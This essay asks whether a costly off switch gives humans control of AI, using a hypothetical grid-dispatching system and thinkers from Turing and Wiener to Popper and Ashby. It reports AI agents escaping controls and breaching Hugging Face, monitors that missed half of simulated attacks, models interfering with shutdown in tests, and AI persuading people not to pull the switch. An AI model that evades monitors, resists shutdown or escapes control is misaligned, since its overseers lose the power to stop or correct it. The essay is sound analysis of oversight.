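# Does being able to switch off a machine count as controlling it when switching it off is costly?

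## What is in dispute when people say a machine can always be switched off?

An off switch is any means of stopping a system, such as a circuit breaker, a command that halts a program, or a company's decision to cut off access to an AI model. Even when the switch works, people may be unwilling to use it, because stopping a machine can hurt the people who stop it. A city may lose its power or a hospital its records, and a firm or an army may fall behind a rival. This is a problem for the common view that humans control a machine because someone can turn it off whatever it does.

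Whether people control a machine that they can switch off only at great loss depends on what control means. On the narrow view, they control it if they can shut it down or replace it. On the broad view, they control it only if they can reliably direct the outcomes it brings about. Someone who holds the narrow view will treat the loss as a reason to think hard before using the switch, but will say that people still have control. Someone who holds the broad view will doubt that people can direct outcomes with a switch nobody dares to use.

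### A grid without its dispatchers

In a hypothetical case, an AI system dispatches power for a regional grid, deciding minute by minute which plants run, and how hard, so that supply matches demand. Control-room staff used to do this, but the system did it somewhat better, so the company stopped hiring, and the last people who knew the work have left. A working switch in the control room disconnects the system from the plants. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to use the switch. Here it is the head of the grid company, but it could also be a regulator or a minister. If the overseer throws the switch, nobody in the building can balance the grid by hand, and parts of the region lose power until the company finds people who can.

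It is easy to overstate what switching off costs in a case like this, because two losses arrive together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day of electricity is worth 100 to the region (net of running costs) when trained staff do the dispatching, 110 when the AI system does it, and 20 when the system is off and the staff are gone. Switching off lowers the day's value from 110 to 20. That fall of 90 has two parts:

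- The shutdown cost, written C, is what the region loses measured against a baseline in which the company had kept a working alternative to the machine: 100 − 20 = 80.
- The forgone benefit is the gain the machine would have brought above that baseline: 110 − 100 = 10. It is not part of C.

C excludes the benefit lost at shutdown because people give up some benefit whenever they switch off a useful machine. If that loss counted as a shutdown cost, every useful machine would be costly to switch off, and the question would only be whether the machine is useful. C measures the harm that comes from having given up the alternative. If the company had kept a shift of trained dispatchers, C would be close to zero and the overseer would give up only the 10. These figures are for a single day, and the losses continue until someone can do the work again.

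Dependence means having no workable way to do without a machine. The region in the example depends on its AI system, and would even if the system dispatched only as well as the old staff. There would then be no forgone benefit, but C would still be 80 once the staff had gone.

Arguments about off switches often confuse three situations that could arise in the same control room. In the first, the overseer throws the switch and the system keeps running, perhaps because of a fault or because copies of it run on other computers. In the second, the switch works, a trained shift takes over within minutes, and electricity becomes slightly more expensive. In the third, the switch works and the power goes out. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but successful interference would belong to the first situation, which is a separate problem. Neither side would say that a switch that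 doesn't work gives control, and few people worry about the second situation. The narrow and broad views disagree about the third, where the switch works but using it has severe consequences.

### The argument from Turing to Joy

The idea of controlling intelligent machines by cutting their power goes back at least to *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the British mathematician Alan Turing gave on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. Turing (1951) reasoned that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joking but fairly sensible suggestion that we might be able to keep machines in their place this way.

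Turing's own sentence is weaker than that. It opens with "Even if we could" and is about humiliation, and he did not ask whether a power cut would be enough. In another talk from about the same time, he said that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). So Turing gives the narrow view little support, although he supplied its best-known image. The image also works only if people can manage without the machine while the power is off. A region with no dispatchers cannot, so it has no good strategic moment to cut the power.

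Nine years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener went after the assumption directly. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described what he took to be the ordinary person's attitude: people made the machine, so its operation must be "at any time open to human interference and to a change in policy". He wanted this rejected in its entirety. (The phrase runs the two views of control together, since interference is what an off switch provides, while changing the policy comes closer to directing outcomes.)

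Wiener argued that because machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished. Criticism is useless by then, just as a driver's reaction is useless once the car has hit the wall. He added that being able to change the machine's course is not enough to avert a disaster, because people may lack the knowledge to see that they should. With a fast enough machine, he warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body does not signal its own position.

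One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine whose actions are too fast and irrevocable to interfere with had better be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

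This is a good argument that a working switch is not sufficient for control, but it does not address what is lost by using the switch. The bottle maker would have gained by stopping his factory and could have done so at any time, but he lacked the information he needed. The overseer of the grid may know that the AI system is behaving badly, have hours to think about it, and still hesitate. Wiener came nearer to this problem in a passage on slavery. He wrote that slaveholders want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but that these qualities conflict: a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. The master presumably kept every legal power over the slave, but Wiener attributed the reversal to the slave's intelligence and did not ask what the master would have lost by sending him away.

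Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist behind IBM's checkers-playing program, replied in the same journal that September. Wiener had cited such programs, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, as evidence that machines escape their makers' complete control. Samuel rejected this. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what has been put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) was still critical in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Commenting on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's, he described the "almost paranoid obsession" with automation that Wiener later developed, and judged the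 fears largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done.

If Samuel was right, no machine will have purposes of its own that lead it to resist being switched off. That is reassuring, but it leaves most of the dispute unresolved. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he asked, which requires no will. People can also come to depend on machines that have no will. A city with no other source of water, for example, cannot safely stop its water pumps. The good that computers have done does not count against the worry that switching them off could cause harm, since the machines people come to depend on are usually ones that do them good.

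The claim about what we would lose by switching machines off appears in full in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. He threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed it. Moen (2019) recounts this history in *The Unabomber's Ethics* and concedes that discussing such ideas risks rewarding violence, but argues that they are already widely known and that the worst situation is one in which nobody subjects them to careful criticism.

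In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, FC (1995) supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. He expects control to pass to machines gradually, rather than through people deliberately handing it over or machines seizing it. People let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make intelligently. By then the machines are in effective control. People cannot just turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

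This argument makes two separable claims, that people can no longer do the work and that stopping the machines would be fatal. In the grid example, the first claim explains a smaller version of the second, since the lights go out because the dispatchers have gone. The example also shows that the argument doesn't need FC's extravagant premise. Losing one skill to one machine can make switching it off very harmful without making it suicidal.

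The weak step in the argument is from switching off being costly to humans having lost control. Kaczynski, writing as FC, said that people would have "no practical choice" but to accept the machines' decisions, and he treated this as the end of human control. A defender of the narrow view will reply that an impractical choice is still a choice, and Kaczynski gave no argument against that. Moen objects instead that Kaczynski counted only the harms of technology, and that he treated a hardship caused by technology as far worse than an equal one caused by nature. These objections seriously weaken his call to destroy industrial society, but they do much less damage to the passage on dependence, which is a prediction and could come true whatever one thinks of that call. Moen rejects the theory as a whole but holds that some of Kaczynski's worries about technological development deserve serious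 attention.

FC's next paragraph considers the opposite case, in which humans keep control of the large systems, and expects a tiny elite to hold that control. It matters who the overseer is, even if we don't share his forecast of what the elite would do. "Humans can switch it off" may mean in practice that one company's management can, while the people who would lose their electricity have no say.

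Many readers came across the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy in the technology magazine Wired. Joy had read it in a book about intelligent machines by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who quoted it under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Joy dated his unease about technology to the day he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. He reprinted the passage as the one in the book that had troubled him most, and named its source as Kaczynski, the bomber whose manifesto it came from.

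By this point people were using the word "control" for different worries. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (Elkus, 2019) separates several of them. In the tradition that descends from Wiener, a machine does something its designer neither wanted nor foresaw, and the usual remedy is to specify its behaviour better. Elkus finds a darker conception in the political theorist Langdon Winner: people take up a technology to improve their lives and end up dependent on it, with no meaningful control, though no machine has rebelled or even misbehaved. In one of Elkus's illustrations, combat becomes too fast for people to follow, and defence experts advise the politicians they serve that they can respond only by handing even more of the fighting over to machines. Elkus gives illustrations but no measurements, so the essay supports the claim that this can happen but offers little evidence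 of how often it does. A costly off switch belongs with Winner's worry, because better specification would make the grid's AI system less likely to need switching off but would not change C.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In 2026 AI agents escaped their intended controls at OpenAI and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an Axios article, surveyed what companies were doing to stop such agents. It quoted President Trump, who put the narrow view plainly when he said people will "always have something to stop them". The article itself expressed less certainty, noting that a company can turn off individual servers, but that the strongest AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

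Much of the work that Axios describes addresses Wiener's problem of finding out in time. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, another AI developer, tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and the monitors reliably caught only eight. Other measures are designed to stop agents rather than detect problems. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs to continue.

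None of these measures addresses what customers lose while the system is off. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense for an agent whose work can wait until morning, but it would black out part of the region if it were applied to the AI system that runs the grid and staff were slow to clear a false alarm. US lawmakers have proposed making off switches for AI mandatory, but a rule that required only a working switch would change nothing for the grid company, which already has one.

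## What is the case for treating the off switch as control?

People who bring up the off switch usually want to calm fears about AI, and few claim that having one is all that control means. Anyone who defends that narrow definition therefore has to build much of the case. Four arguments look promising. Two draw on published philosophy, Harry Frankfurt's account of action and Karl Popper's account of democracy, though neither man was writing about machines. The other two are reconstructions. One is that whoever can end an arrangement sets the terms on which it continues, and the other is that people can test a switch but can hardly test a power to direct outcomes.

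### Who appeals to the switch

In a TED talk, the software engineer Grady Booch said that "we can always unplug them". 33rd Square's *Grady Booch Says We Should Not Fear Superintelligent AI* (2017) quotes the reasons he gave just before that line. He argued that a dangerous superintelligence would need dominion over the whole world, and that nobody is building AIs that control the weather or command "capricious, chaotic humans". He added that such a machine would have to compete with human economies for resources. According to Philosophy Talk's *Turbo-Charging the Mind*, Booch also expects people to teach their own morals to AI systems, with the ability to unplug them as a further safeguard.

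So Booch treats unplugging as a backstop for machines that he expects to have limited reach. He is probably right about most such machines. But the grid's AI system also has limited reach, since it commands nobody and does one job in one region, and unplugging it would still black out part of that region.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He opposes this response and names nobody who gives it, so his remark is weak evidence of how many hold the view. He replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps to prevent its use. This is a reason to expect that we will lose control, but not a reason to define control differently, since neither view counts a switch that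 doesn't work as control.

People close to the industry made more guarded claims in September 2026. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most AI labs have ways to shut down their systems, though he thought lawmakers might need to make them mandatory. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, granted in an interview reported in Zee News' *‘Before a swarm hacks the internet’* that a kill switch "probably would work on a lot of AIs for now". He added that it would take quite a lot of switches, and that the switches might soon fail if a swarm of AI agents hacked its way across the internet. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the technology analyst Ray Wang said that "you should be able to turn something off", but added that this isn't easy.

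The claim is most plausible for a single system. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French research centre CNRS, says in tv3.lt's *Mokslininkai įspėja* that nobody controls AI as a whole, but that people can switch off a particular system if they control the machines and services it depends on. The grid company meets that condition. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) as "the ability to interrupt the execution of an AI agent's action". This definition leaves open whether someone who can stop an agent controls it.

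### The driver who coasts downhill

Frankfurt's 1978 paper *The Problem of Action* asks what makes raising your arm an action when a twitch of the arm is not. Frankfurt argued that it depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. He rejected the answer many philosophers give, that an action is a movement with the right kind of cause, such as a belief and a desire.

In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci quotes Frankfurt's example of guidance. A car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci describes this as passive control, since a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

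On an ordinary day, the overseer of the grid closely resembles this driver. The AI system balances supply and demand, and the overseer does nothing because nothing needs doing. This inactivity doesn't show that the overseer has lost control. Frankfurt's example is a good answer to the view that handing work to a machine is enough to lose control of it.

However, Frankfurt's driver also has a steering wheel. Just before the example, Frankfurt ties guidance to a readiness to make "compensatory adjustments", which tend to ensure that the behaviour achieves its end. A driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back and continue to his destination. An off switch allows no such adjustments, because it can only stop the machine. The overseer is more like a train passenger sitting next to the emergency brake, who is ready and able to stop the train but is not driving it.

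The word "prepared" is also a problem for the narrow view. An overseer who would never accept a blackout has a working switch but isn't prepared to use it, and so may fail Frankfurt's own test. Whether the serious consequences of switching a machine off remove the ability to do so is a separate question.

Frankfurt's work is hard to use in support of this case for another reason. In a 1969 paper, he imagined someone who stands ready to make another man act in a certain way but never has to interfere, because the man acts that way anyway. Frankfurt held that the man was responsible for what he did, even though he could not have done otherwise. If standing ready were enough for control, the bystander would control an act he played no part in. Di Nucci argues that the example is incompatible with Frankfurt's account of guidance, and that it works only if we don't understand action in terms of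 guidance. Other philosophers have developed theories from that account, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, argues that the versions proposed so far are problematic. The example of the driver still holds, because we can agree that he controls his car without accepting any theory of action. But it is convincing because of all the things he could do, and stopping is only one of them.

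### The power to end an arrangement

Suppose an office can cancel its cleaning contract at a month's notice. The manager doesn't tell the cleaners which room to start with, and may know nothing about cleaning, but they stay within what the manager will accept because they want to keep the contract. A defender of the narrow view can say the same about machines. The grid's AI system runs only as long as the overseer allows it to, so the overseer can attach conditions, for example that hospitals must be the last to lose power. This works even if the system neither knows nor cares about being switched off, because the firm that supplies it wants to keep the customer and will adjust the system to meet the conditions.

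The argument is that the switch affects what the machine does even if nobody ever uses it. The closest claim in political science is Przeworski's, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, that the mere possibility of changing governments can avoid violence. This supports the more general idea that a power of removal can change people's behaviour without anyone using it, though the claim is about keeping the peace and doesn't show that governments do what voters want.

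The argument works best for conditions that a machine can break without doing much damage. If the system charges slightly too much for electricity, the overseer can notice, complain, and threaten to end the contract. The argument works badly when a single breach is disastrous. If the system overloads a line and destroys a transformer, the overseer can switch it off a minute later, but the transformer will still need replacing. IT Brew accurately describes a kill switch as a way to shut an agent down before it can do "more damage", since shutting it down doesn't undo earlier damage. Fear of losing the contract may make the supplier more careful beforehand, but the supplier can only guard against failures it foresees, and many of the worst failures of complex systems are ones nobody foresaw.

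Being able to end an arrangement also does not mean that the region sets its terms, since the supplier can usually end it too. If the region cannot manage without the system, but the supplier can manage well without the region, we should expect the supplier to set most of the terms.

### Dismissing rulers and executives

Popper's account of democracy gives the narrow view its best support. In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists from Plato to Marx had all asked who should rule. He wanted to replace this with the practical question of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thought the simplest answer was to let a majority vote dismiss the government. He didn't claim that the majority would always, or even usually, be right. He quoted Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate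 a policy but that "we are all able to judge it".

Judging a result takes less knowledge than producing it. Most voters could not write a national budget, but they can tell whether they have become poorer. Similarly, the head of the grid company could not balance the grid by hand, but can see whether the lights are on and what the electricity costs. As machines get better at their work, fewer people will be able to direct them in detail. If control requires detailed direction, people will lose control of every machine that is much better than they are at its job, however well it behaves, whereas they may be able to keep control if being able to switch it off is enough.

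Company boards are a similar case, though this part of the argument is a reconstruction. Directors meet a few times a year and don't decide which supplier to use or how to word an advertisement. They appoint a chief executive, watch the results, and dismiss the executive if the results are bad. We don't normally say that a board has lost control of a company because it leaves such decisions to the chief executive. A defender of the narrow view can fairly ask why we should hold the overseers of machines to a stricter standard.

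Popper, however, did not think that the power of dismissal puts the people in charge. He wrote that "nowhere do the people actually rule", because governments do, and he offered dismissal as a way to stop a bad ruler from doing too much harm. On his view, an off switch would limit the damage done by a machine that people don't direct. It may be sensible to settle for that, but someone who does has given up on directing the machine, so it is odd to cite them as evidence that people direct it.

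A bigger difficulty is that dismissal only controls rulers if someone acceptable can take over. Popper objected to proportional representation partly because a vote can go against a government without removing it. A governing party that loses its majority can look for the smallest party strong enough to keep it in power, and its leader can stay in office against the wishes of most voters. He preferred a system with two main parties, in which voters can hold a government to account for its record and a responsible opposition explains what the government should have done instead. Voters in such a system also choose a new government when they remove the old one.

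It matters how good the successor is, as well as whether there is one. Project Syndicate's *democracy without democrats* praises Popper's definition for its precision, but objects that it gives no help in some cases where the people who lose power believe in democracy. The obvious worry is that their successors may not. A board has the same problem if nobody else can run the company. It may keep its full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but an executive who knows there is no replacement has little reason to fear dismissal.

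Voters who dismiss a government can replace it with the opposition, but the grid company has nothing to replace its AI system with if the overseer switches it off. Popper's argument would apply much better if the company had kept its dispatchers or had a second system ready to run.

### Testing the switch

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the grid company controls its AI system. On the narrow view, an inspector can visit the control room, throw the switch, and time how long the system's commands take to stop reaching the power plants. The test has a clear result, and the inspector can repeat it every year. On the broad view, the inspector would have to find out whether people can reliably direct the system's outcomes, including in emergencies nobody has thought of. Ten years of good outcomes would not show this, because a system that people direct could have the same record as one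 that merely happened to do what they wanted.

Parts of this argument appear in the public debate, although nobody there uses them against the broad view. NDTV Profit reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California has proposed requiring independently tested emergency shutoffs, and that Senator John Kennedy has compared an AI shutdown mechanism to the safety shutoffs on heavy machinery and jet skis. HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch» για την ΑΙ* reports that Clark, speaking to the BBC, asked whether a third party could verify that a company has a kill switch.

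The argument gives regulators a good reason to require switches, since a rule that nobody can check is not much use. But it is a poor reason to define control as having a switch. Doctors can measure temperature far more easily than health, but they don't define health as having a normal temperature.

A switch can also pass every test and then go unused. An inspection can show that the switch stops the system, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would use it in an emergency. According to Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks a superintelligent AI will "persuade the people in charge of the switch not to pull the switch". The grid's AI system would not need that ability, because fear of a blackout would be enough to keep people from switching it off.

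High shutdown costs also make the test less informative. Kennedy's jet ski is easy to test because it floats when the engine cuts out. A full test of the grid's switch would black out part of the region, so the company will prefer to test it on a simulator, or with the AI system temporarily disconnected from the plants. It will learn that the switch works, but not how the hospitals would cope or how long the overseer would hesitate. So the claim that we can test a switch is least convincing when C is high, which is when we most need to know whether the switch gives control.

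### Why replacing is more than stopping

On the narrow view, people control a machine if they can shut it down or replace it. The power to replace a machine is very different from the power to shut it down, because people can choose the replacement based on what it will do.

Suppose that when electricity runs short, the AI system cuts off hospitals before factories. An overseer who can only shut it down must choose between accepting this and causing a blackout. If the company has a second system in reserve that cuts off factories first, the overseer can swap the systems and get the result they want. With ten systems in reserve, each with different priorities, the overseer could choose among outcomes in some detail. As the options increase, the power to replace systems comes closer to the power to direct outcomes, which control requires on the broad view. An overseer who could bear the losses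 from each swap could steer, though clumsily, by replacing one system after another.

The power to replace therefore makes the narrow view more attractive but weakens the argument from testing. To choose a good replacement, the overseer has to know how it will behave in a shortage, which is as hard to verify as any other claim about outcomes. Popper's argument, by contrast, supports a power to replace rulers, but gives much less support to a power to remove them and leave the office empty. Someone who uses both arguments to defend the narrow view is therefore defending two different kinds of control.

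The word "or" in the definition also creates a problem. A person who can shut a machine down but cannot replace it still meets the definition, and the grid's overseer is in that position. The same problem arises whenever a working switch is very costly to use. C is close to zero when a good replacement can take over at once, so a high C means that no such replacement is available, and the narrow view has to rest on the power to stop the machine.

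Being able to switch the AI system off is still useful. If the switch works, the overseer can make sure that the system dispatches no electricity tomorrow, but can't use the switch to make sure that the hospitals get electricity before the factories do.

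## What is the case for requiring the power to direct outcomes?

People who object to what a machine is doing often want a result that switching it off can't produce. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* describes ride prices soaring as people try to flee a terrorist attack. We would want someone to let them leave without paying $100. Switching off the ride service would end the high prices, but then nobody would get a ride. The grid's overseer is in the same position when the AI system cuts off hospitals before factories.

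The case for the broad view is that we care about control mainly because we care about what happens, and a switch determines only whether the machine runs. But "the power to direct outcomes" is vague, and people who have tried to define it precisely disagree on many points, including whether control requires an off switch at all.

### Systems that respond to human reasons

The fullest philosophical account came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many scholars and governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

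Supporters of this requirement argue that being present and able to intervene isn't enough for control. A person may be able to affect one part of a process but not the parts that matter most morally, or may know so little that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) similarly says that meaningful control over decisions to use force cannot simply mean "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch".

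Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go out. The process behind that person's behaviour doesn't respond well enough to a reason they fully accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for controlling it.

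They call the first condition tracking. The machine must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The condition covers what the machine would do if things were different, so a good record doesn't prove that the machine meets it. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures without a mistake. It was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

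The grid's AI system could fail in the same way. Suppose it has never cut off a hospital, but only because every hospital happens to be on a line that is cheap to supply. If a new hospital opened at the end of an expensive line, the system would cut it off in the next shortage, because it bases its cuts on cost. Having an off switch does not make the system take patients' needs into account.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs the system or works with it have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do, so that somebody can answer for the results. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be in no state to act responsibly when he crashes but is to blame for having drunk when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to groups. For example, a pilot may be "locked-in" to a cockpit system that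 prevents him from avoiding a collision. He is answerable if he could have checked the system beforehand and didn't. If he did all he could, the responsibility may lie with the designers.

This fits dependence well. By the time the overseer of the grid has to choose between a misbehaving system and a blackout, the dispatchers are already gone, but we can trace the predicament to the managers who stopped hiring, so we know whom to blame for it. Knowing this gives the overseer no more options, which is one reason tracing without tracking would be a poor account of control.

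The machine needn't track the overseer's reasons, since tracking those of a designer or legislator can be enough. So the grid might be under the meaningful control of its supplier's engineers while the region's residents have no influence over it. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect either. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to cars, treats it as a matter of degree.

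Neither condition includes an off switch. A system that tracked our reasons perfectly would stop when we had good reason to want it stopped. The switch is a safeguard in case the system tracks our reasons less well than we think, and the wolf classifier shows how easily we can make that mistake.

### What else belongs on the list

Some definitions include the switch but place it among other powers. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Control Inversion* (2025), requires five properties for meaningful human control. Applied to the grid, they might come to this:

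- Comprehensibility: the overseer can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: the overseer can make it put hospitals before factories from now on.
- Behavioural boundaries: the overseer can forbid it to load any line beyond a set limit.
- Decision override: the overseer can reverse its decision to cut off one particular hospital.
- Emergency shutdown: the overseer can switch it off.

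An overseer with the first four powers would seldom need the fifth, and could correct most mistakes without causing a blackout. This is a strong practical argument for the broad view, because the narrow view leaves out the powers that would make a costly switch less important.

The list may still be too strict as a definition. Most drivers don't understand the software that manages their engines, but we don't usually say that they have no control of their cars. Comprehensibility has to mean something modest, such as knowing what the car will do when you turn the wheel. Aguirre has a harder case in mind. He argues that people could not keep these powers over a superintelligence, and compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company, so that one day for the executive is fifty for the staff. In a shorter piece, Aguirre comes closer to the problem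 of the grid. As AI systems become more integrated into our lives, he writes, we may be no more able to turn them off than we are to turn off social media or the internet. (Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal definition centred on following instructions to shut down.)

Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that laws and standards conflate control and oversight. On their account, control operates before or during a system's work and prevents failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy, and detects failures, repairs them or gives people an incentive to avoid them in future. An alarm that alerts staff to something odd is part of oversight, but it prevents harm only if the staff then have some control they can use.

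The distinction between control and oversight weakens the comparison between an off switch and the power to dismiss a government or a chief executive. Voters who vote out a government for its record are mostly engaged in oversight, since the harm has happened and they are trying to prevent more. An overseer who stops a machine in time to prevent harm does exercise control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but not much of it. They quote a definition from the literature on company boards, on which control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and an off switch provides only the capacity to terminate.

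*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, proposes modelling AI systems on professional advisers. They would be loyal to human interests, open about what they do, and obliged to obtain informed consent for important decisions, so that people had "real authority" and "not just nominal control". The comparison suits machines that are costly to switch off, because a client can sack a lawyer halfway through a trial but would much rather have one who follows instructions.

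### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues think control depends on whether people can still get what they want, and that most writers are wrong to ask instead whether people can constrain the AI system. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook, who will go hungry however good his harvest is.

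The qualifications matter. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, which is impossible, or whether they win an honest lottery, which they can't do reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise either, because the sun will rise whatever we do. Chin and colleagues then set out four requirements for being in control:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
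- They need a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, over and over.
- Their means of intervening must have requisite variety, or enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

The overseer of the grid can detect problems and decide how to respond, but can intervene only by switching the AI system off. If the system puts factories first, the overseer can't bring it into line with the region's goals. Dependence on the system also limits the goals the region can realistically set. For example, the region could plan to run the grid without the system the following week when the dispatchers still worked there, but it can't do so now.

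Chin and colleagues also hold that we can be in control of one goal and not another. The narrow view is right that the overseer controls whether the AI system runs tomorrow. But it counts this as control of the machine even though the overseer doesn't control whether the hospitals have electricity. That might be harmless for a toy, but the region bought this machine for the electricity.

It also follows that people can keep control without controlling the AI system. A trained shift of dispatchers could reliably keep the region supplied with electricity even if nobody could alter the AI system's priorities. Chin and colleagues say that their framework doesn't require control over AI systems, and that people can lose control through disruption even if no machine gains it.

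### Two responses to eight disturbances

The third requirement comes from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who set out his law of requisite variety in 1956. The law gives a lower limit on how many different outcomes remain possible when someone has only a few ways to respond to many disturbances.

The overseer's choices can be set out in a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. The overseer sees which disturbance has occurred and then picks a response. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

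Suppose the grid faces eight possible disturbances, such as a storm or a failed power plant, and the overseer has two responses, on and off. However the overseer matches responses to disturbances, at least four disturbances must get the same response. By Ashby's assumption, those four lead to four different outcomes, so at least four outcomes remain. To guarantee a single outcome, the overseer would need at least eight responses. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes.

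The assumption behind this argument often fails for off switches, so the argument does not prove that an off switch cannot direct outcomes. When nobody can replace the AI system, switching it off leads to much the same blackout whether the trouble was a storm or a failed plant, so the "off" column contains the same outcome eight times. The overseer can therefore cut eight outcomes to one, a blackout, by leaving the system off. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, which is that with only these two responses, the overseer gets an acceptable result when the running system would have produced one anyway or when a blackout is acceptable. If stopping the machine leads to a safe state, in which it does no further harm, being able to stop it may be enough.

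The calculation also assumes that the overseer chooses only once. A simple thermostat has two responses, heating on and heating off, but it can hold a room close to a chosen temperature because it switches between them all day. Three on-or-off choices in a row give eight possible sequences, or 3 bits, which is enough variety in principle to match eight disturbances, provided the sequences also have the right effects. A switch that people can use often without serious consequences may therefore let them direct outcomes. If each use causes a blackout, they will use it once at most, and it can do little more than stop the machine. The cost of switching off therefore matters to the broad view, apart from the suffering it causes.

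Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. If the owners of a heating system keep it below full power to save fuel, it may fail to warm the building in a blizzard, even though it could have. On their reading, Ashby's law concerns effective variety. An overseer who will never accept a blackout then has one response rather than two, which is 0 bits, so all eight outcomes remain, as if there were no switch. Someone who holds the narrow view will object that the overseer still has the second response and has merely decided not to use it. Ashby's arithmetic can't settle that, because its result depends on which responses we count.

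### Stopping without directing, and directing without stopping

The dispute matters largely because someone can have the power to stop a machine without the power to direct it, or the power to direct it without the power to stop it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People can direct the outcome | People cannot direct the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People can stop it** | Office heating with a working thermostat | The wolf classifier, in the hands of someone who has only the finished program |
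| **People cannot stop it** | A glider in flight | Air France Flight 447 after its crew lost control |

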